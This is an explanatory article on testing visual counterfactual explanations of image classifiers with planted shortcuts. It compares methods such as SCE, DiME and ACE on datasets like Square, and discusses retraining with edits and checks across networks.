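An unrestricted edit may show more than fragility. A network can learn faint predictive patterns, and an edit restricted to realistic images will hide them if its generator cannot draw them. But the speckle in an unrestricted edit may also come from a defect in the classifier, so speckle alone is not evidence of a learned feature. Researchers can check which kind of edit finds the classifier's real features when those features are known, as in experiments with planted shortcuts.

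For other classifiers, it would help to measure how much of what the classifier responds to is left out when edits are limited to a generator's images. Near a given image, changing the generator's code can move the picture only in certain directions, and a researcher can calculate the share of the classifier's squared gradient that lies along them. The share is 24 per cent for the linear classifier with a generator that changes only the stroke. The further the share falls below 100 per cent, the more the generator leaves out of what the classifier responds to near that image, even if the edit produces a convincing 4. The share alone would not show whether the missing part was a learned pattern or a defect.

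## Testing edits against features known in advance

To judge whether an edit is right, a researcher needs a list of the features the classifier uses, and nobody has one for an ordinary digit network. Researchers can supply part of the list by planting a shortcut in the training data. If nearly every 4 in the training set has a bright dot in the corner, and the network turns out to depend on the dot, edits from 9 to 4 should often add it.

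### Planting a shortcut

A planted-shortcut experiment has four steps:

1. Alter or select the training images so that an irrelevant feature nearly always accompanies one class.
2. Train the classifier on them.
3. Switch the feature on and off in test images, change nothing else, and check that the classifier's answer changes.
4. Generate edits and count how often they change the planted feature.

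The third step matters because a network may ignore a planted feature or use it only sometimes. For example, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) coloured half of the 0s in MNIST red and left the remaining digits white. When they grouped maps of the pixels behind each answer, the 0s fell into two clusters, one where the network had relied on colour and one where it had relied on shape.

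The check is easiest with artificial images. In the Square dataset, a small square lies on a plain background, and the class depends only on whether the square is bright or dark. In the biased training set, the brightness of the background matches the class in 98 per cent of images. Delzer and Bender drew new images covering every combination of square and background brightness and ran their classifier on all of them. The classifier relied almost entirely on the background. Its accuracy was 51.1 per cent on a balanced test set and 1.8 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of class and background.

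Adding or removing a feature in a photograph requires a separate edit. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) copies an object's pixels from one photograph into another, or removes an object and fills the gap. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses a diffusion model to change suspected shortcuts, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray, without changing the class.

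### Four searches and a known answer

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* used planted shortcuts to compare four editing methods. Its own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), first trains a smoother copy of the classifier, partly on adversarial images. It then follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, restores the parts of the image that need not change, and stops when the original classifier's prediction changes. To make a second edit of the same image, it blocks the changes made in the first.

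The other three methods were ACE, which is the filtered attack by Jeanneret and colleagues; DiME, an earlier method from the same group; and FastDiME, a faster relative of both. All four rely on a diffusion model, and the comparison did not include a plain pixel search. The closest to one is a version of SCE that does not pass the image and gradient through the diffusion model.

The table gives the results on Square. The third column shows how many of the successful edits also changed the answer of a second network, trained from a new random start to imitate the first. The fourth shows the rate at which edits mainly changed the background, divided by the rate at which the background dominated the classifier's decision, so the ideal is 100 per cent. The last shows the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared after retraining with the edits.

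| Method | Answer changed | Second network agrees | Background changed, relative to its real role | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7% | −3.3% |
| SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 104% | 93.4% |
| SCE without the diffusion step | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55% | 32.8% |
| SCE without the smooth copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

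DiME and FastDiME hardly ever changed the background, even though the classifier relied almost entirely on it. A reader who saw only their edits would have named the wrong feature. Using a diffusion model therefore does not guarantee that a search will find the feature a classifier depends on, even one as simple as background brightness.

The version without the diffusion step did worse than full SCE but better than DiME and FastDiME on most measures. Only about a fifth of its attempts changed both networks' answers, compared with 96 per cent for full SCE. Retraining with its edits still removed a third of the errors, so some of the edits must have captured the shortcut. This only weakly supports pixel searches in general, because this version kept the smooth copy and the other aids. Removing the smooth copy did far more damage than removing the diffusion step.

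In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) made sparse edits directly to images and exposed ImageNet classifiers that relied on spurious features. Nobody had planted those features. The method also needs a robust classifier.

### A pixel search and a planted dot

The earlier linear classifier shows how a plain pixel search could fail such a test while describing the classifier correctly. Suppose the classifier has also learned a shortcut, a dot of four background pixels in the corner, each with a weight of 1.5. The ten stroke pixels still have weights of 1, and the other 770 have weights of 0.2 or −0.2. The score must still rise by 4 to change the label from 9 to 4.

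Adding the full dot raises the score by 6, so the dot alone is enough. But the smallest L2 edit spreads its changes in proportion to the weights, whose squared length is 9 + 10 + 30.8 = 49.8. Each dot pixel brightens by only 0.12, and the dot supplies 18 per cent of the effect:

$$\frac{4 \times 1.5^2}{49.8} \approx 0.18.$$

Anyone counting visible dots would record a failure here but a success for the smallest L1 edit, even though the classifier is the same. The L1 edit puts all its change into the dot, equivalent to about two and two-thirds white pixels. A fair test of a pixel search should therefore measure both whether people notice the dot and how much of the edit's effect comes from the planted region, by applying that part of the edit separately.

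### Retraining with the edits

Instead of counting, researchers can ask whether the edits are good enough to repair the classifier. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors* introduced the procedure in 2023. (*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) takes its name from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading other signals.) It works as follows:

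1. Edit each training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. Have a teacher compare the edit with the original and decide whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, add the edited image to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and test it on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

Suppose the search adds the planted dot to a 9 and the classifier now calls it a 4. The teacher still labels the image a 9, so it joins the training set with that label. After enough of these images are added, the dot no longer predicts the class, and the network has to use something else. If accuracy then rises on dotted 9s and undotted 4s, where the shortcut hurt accuracy most, the edits had captured something the classifier used.

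The teacher can be a person, but large experiments usually use an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the shortcut. The share of errors removed is

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extra images alone could explain the improvement. On Square, retraining with SCE edits raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent. Random variations, generated by the same diffusion model without using the classifier, raised it only to 54.9 per cent. In a separate test, a teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. The random variations are the fairer control, because a random teacher adds wrong labels, which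 would harm the classifier whatever edits were used.

Bender and colleagues also compared edits made before and after the repair. At first, the Square edits changed the background, and the face edits changed a copyright tag that the researchers had linked to smiling. After the repair, the Square edits changed the square and the face edits changed the facial expression. The edits changed when the classifier did, which is useful evidence against the objection that the generator supplies their content. But these are selected examples, and Bender and colleagues do not count how often the shift happened.

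### Nine biased training sets

Delzer and Bender ran the repair on nine biased training sets, again using only SCE to make the edits. Eight of the sets had 1,000 images each, including the validation images, with eight training images in each of the rarest groups. In the symmetric sets, the shortcut matched the class 98 per cent of the time in both classes. In the asymmetric sets, it appeared in half the images of one class and almost none of the other.

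| Shortcut | Average accuracy, before → after | Worst group, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Background brightness, symmetric | 51.1 → 94.5 | 1.8 → 88.3 |
| Background brightness, asymmetric | 68.1 → 91.5 | 12.0 → 78.0 |
| Watermark on smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3 → 79.6 | 7.3 → 51.2 |
| Watermark on smiling faces, asymmetric | 59.4 → 86.6 | 1.0 → 84.4 |
| Gender, for blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 → 79.1 | 38.2 → 52.1 |
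| Gender, for blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 → 87.2 | 40.6 → 67.9 |
| Hospital, for tumours, symmetric | 55.3 → 78.7 | 9.2 → 45.9 |
| Hospital, for tumours, asymmetric | 75.4 → 75.4 | 42.1 → 36.2 |
| Size, for ovarian follicles | 72.5 → 83.9 | 48.1 → 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender compared the repair with edits to four repair methods that do not generate images but need labels marking which images contain the shortcut. The repair with edits does not need those labels, yet it had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine cases, though the highest worst-group accuracy in only four.

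In the tumour test, the edited tissue looked plausible. Some edits changed the cells and others changed the colour cast that distinguished the two hospitals, as they should if the method works. Yet after the attempted repair the classifier was less accurate on the worst group, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The fault may lie in the edits, the teacher or the retraining, and it is hard to tell which in a field where few people can judge the pictures.

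The study is not an independent replication, despite its title. Bender developed both SCE and the repair method, and five of the accuracies after repair match those Bender and colleagues reported to the decimal, so they presumably come from the same runs.

### A planted water jet

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026) starts from a list of candidate features instead of a gradient. A large pretrained network turns the image into a vector, and a dictionary splits the vector into thousands of directions, many of which correspond to recognisable features. The method moves the vector along one direction, to the limit of the range seen in real images. A diffusion model then generates the corresponding image, which the method passes to the classifier.

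To plant a shortcut, the researchers trained the classifier only on photographs of fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The method then had to find the jet among 6,144 directions. An estimate made without generating any images predicted that editing the jet would change the classifier's answer on 444 images. The generated edits changed the answer on 109, and a further check confirmed that the jet had changed as intended in 92 of those, which ranked the jet first. Another direction fell from 309 predicted changes to 4 confirmed ones, which is a good reason to test the generated images as well as the estimates.

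Retraining with edits along three directions judged irrelevant, including the jet, raised accuracy from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent on images without a jet, but only from 98.8 to 99.3 per cent on images with one. The improvement came mostly where dependence on the jet would have caused errors. However, the researchers had used the same jet direction from the dictionary to select the training images, so they already knew the dictionary contained it. They describe the result as a check on the ranking, not a discovery.

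The paper compared its edits with those of SCE, ACE, DiME, FastDiME and a diffusion autoencoder, but again not with those of a plain pixel search. The new method removed more errors than SCE on blond hair (35.5 against 23.4 per cent) but fewer on Square (77.0 against 90.6 per cent).

### How far to trust the repair score

The three comparisons give very different results for the same methods on Square. The middle row shows Bender and colleagues' accuracies converted into the share of errors removed.

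| Source | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* | 0% | 9% | −3% | 93% |
| Bender and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 76% | 89% |
| *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* | 39% | 69% | 66% | 91% |

SCE does well every time, but the scores of the other methods seem to depend heavily on the details of the experiment. ACE scored 39 per cent, with an equally large standard deviation across four runs. In the newest comparison, DiME removed 69 per cent of the errors even though only 8 per cent of the images had an edit that changed the answers of both the classifier and a second network. The paper concedes that a few good edits may be enough to repair a classifier on such simple images. A high repair score therefore shows that some of the edits contained the shortcut, but it is little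 evidence that the rest did.

The paper also argues that the repair score is its only measure that adversarial edits cannot inflate, because an edit without meaning "teaches the student nothing". That seems too strong, since a speckled 9 that the network labels a 4 would go back into training as a 9, which is a form of adversarial training. Whether this raised accuracy would depend on whether the speckle had been causing errors on the test images.

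An edit could capture a faint predictive pattern exactly and still fail the repair test. A planted dot stops predicting the class in the balanced test set, so a network that unlearns it makes fewer errors. But a faint pattern that real 4s share still predicts the class there, and unlearning it could lower accuracy, as adversarial training sometimes does.

Success is not quite conclusive either. Correctly labelled dotted 9s would help the network wherever they came from, even if the generator would have drawn them regardless of what the network had learned. A stricter control would be to retrain the network with edits made for a second network that had never learned the shortcut. If those edits helped just as much, the repair would be better evidence about the generator than about the first network.

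### What a planted feature leaves out

Every shortcut in these experiments is something people can see and name, such as a jet, a tag or a colour cast, which gives an advantage to methods that produce visible, nameable changes. None of the three comparisons included a plain pixel search, so the success of these methods does not show that such a search works, and it provides little evidence about the faint patterns that a pixel search tends to find.

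To test directly whether speckle in an edit can reveal something the network learned, researchers could instead add the same speckle, too faint to notice, to every 4 in the training set. They would then confirm that adding it to a 9 changes the network's classification. A generator trained on clean digits probably could not draw the speckle, but a pixel search might recover it. The cosine similarity between the edit and the planted speckle would measure how closely they match. For two unrelated random patterns over 784 pixels, the similarity is typically about 0.04, so a value of 0.5 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

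A planted feature is also rarely the only shortcut. When Delzer and Bender grouped heat maps of the tissue images, they found clusters based on a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. In the blond-hair images, the clusters often followed the background colour. An edit that changed the black bar would count as a miss, even though the classifier might rely on the bar.

### The same edit on other images

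An ordinary classifier has no planted feature to compare an edit against, so the edit has to be checked in other ways. One is to take an edit that changed the classifier's answer for one image from 9 to 4, add it to several hundred other images of 9s, and count how many answers change. If few do, the edit probably depended on details of the first image. It could still be meaningful, because loops sit in slightly different places and an edit that erases part of one loop may miss the next. The digits should therefore be aligned before the test.

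If most answers change, the classifier responds to the pattern in general, but the pattern may still not belong to real 4s. Apart from clipping, the edit in the linear example adds 4 to the score of every 9, so it changes the answer for every 9 with a score above −4, whatever the weights mean. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* runs a version of this check by moving many images along the same dictionary direction. It also warns that a universal adversarial pattern, which works on many images and networks, would pass most of the paper's measures.

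To help separate the two cases, one could multiply the faint part of the edit, without any visible stroke, pixel by pixel with each real 4 and 9 that the network has not seen, and sum the products for each image. If the sums are usually higher for 4s, the pattern predicts the class in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues define. If they are no higher, the pattern as a whole is probably not a feature of real 4s, although the classifier responds to it.

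### The same edit on other networks

Testing an edit on a second network with a different random start screens out most accidental defects. The third column of this section's first table reports such a check. The results were even more uneven on faces with a copyright tag, where the second network agreed with 100 per cent of SCE's successful edits, 55.9 per cent of ACE's, 14.8 per cent of FastDiME's and 12.4 per cent of DiME's. Passing an edit through a diffusion model evidently does not stop it from exploiting one network's defects. The check favours SCE, whose search already follows the gradient of a copy. It is also milder than a test on an independently trained network, because the second network was trained to imitate the first.

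*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) also uses counterfactual edits to compare classifiers, checking the relative change in their outputs for signs of spurious correlations.

When the shortcut was planted, a third network makes the check more informative. Suppose network A was trained on the images with dotted 4s, network B on the same images but from a different random initialization, and network C on the original images without dots. Suppose also that an edit changes A's answer from 9 to 4.

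| B's answer changes | C's answer changes | Likely content of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A defect, or an arrangement of features peculiar to A |
| Yes | No | The dot, or something else that only the dotted training set taught |
| Yes | Yes | A stroke or faint pattern that both training sets share, or overlaps common to all three networks |

The oracle in the repair test serves as C. Without B, the procedure cannot distinguish a dot from a defect, since both change A's answer but not the oracle's. People still have to look at the picture for the last row.

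### The distance to a real 4

The remaining check compares the length of the edit with the distance from the original to the nearest real image of the target class. For Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's decision tree, that distance was about nine times the length of the edit, so the edit cannot have redrawn the digit. An edit nearly as long as the distance to a real 4 is large enough to change the digit's shape, but it may just add noise.

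A short edit can still contain a learned feature. A dot of four white pixels has an L2 length of 2, while the nearest real images in Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's test were typically about 7 away. By length alone, the dot would look much more like an adversarial perturbation than a new digit, even though the network learned it. Comparing lengths is more useful when the researcher also knows the size of the planted feature. If the search succeeds with an edit of length 0.6, the classifier must be responding to a fainter version of the dot or to something else. Keeping only the part of the edit that falls on the dot's pixels and running the classifier again would show which.
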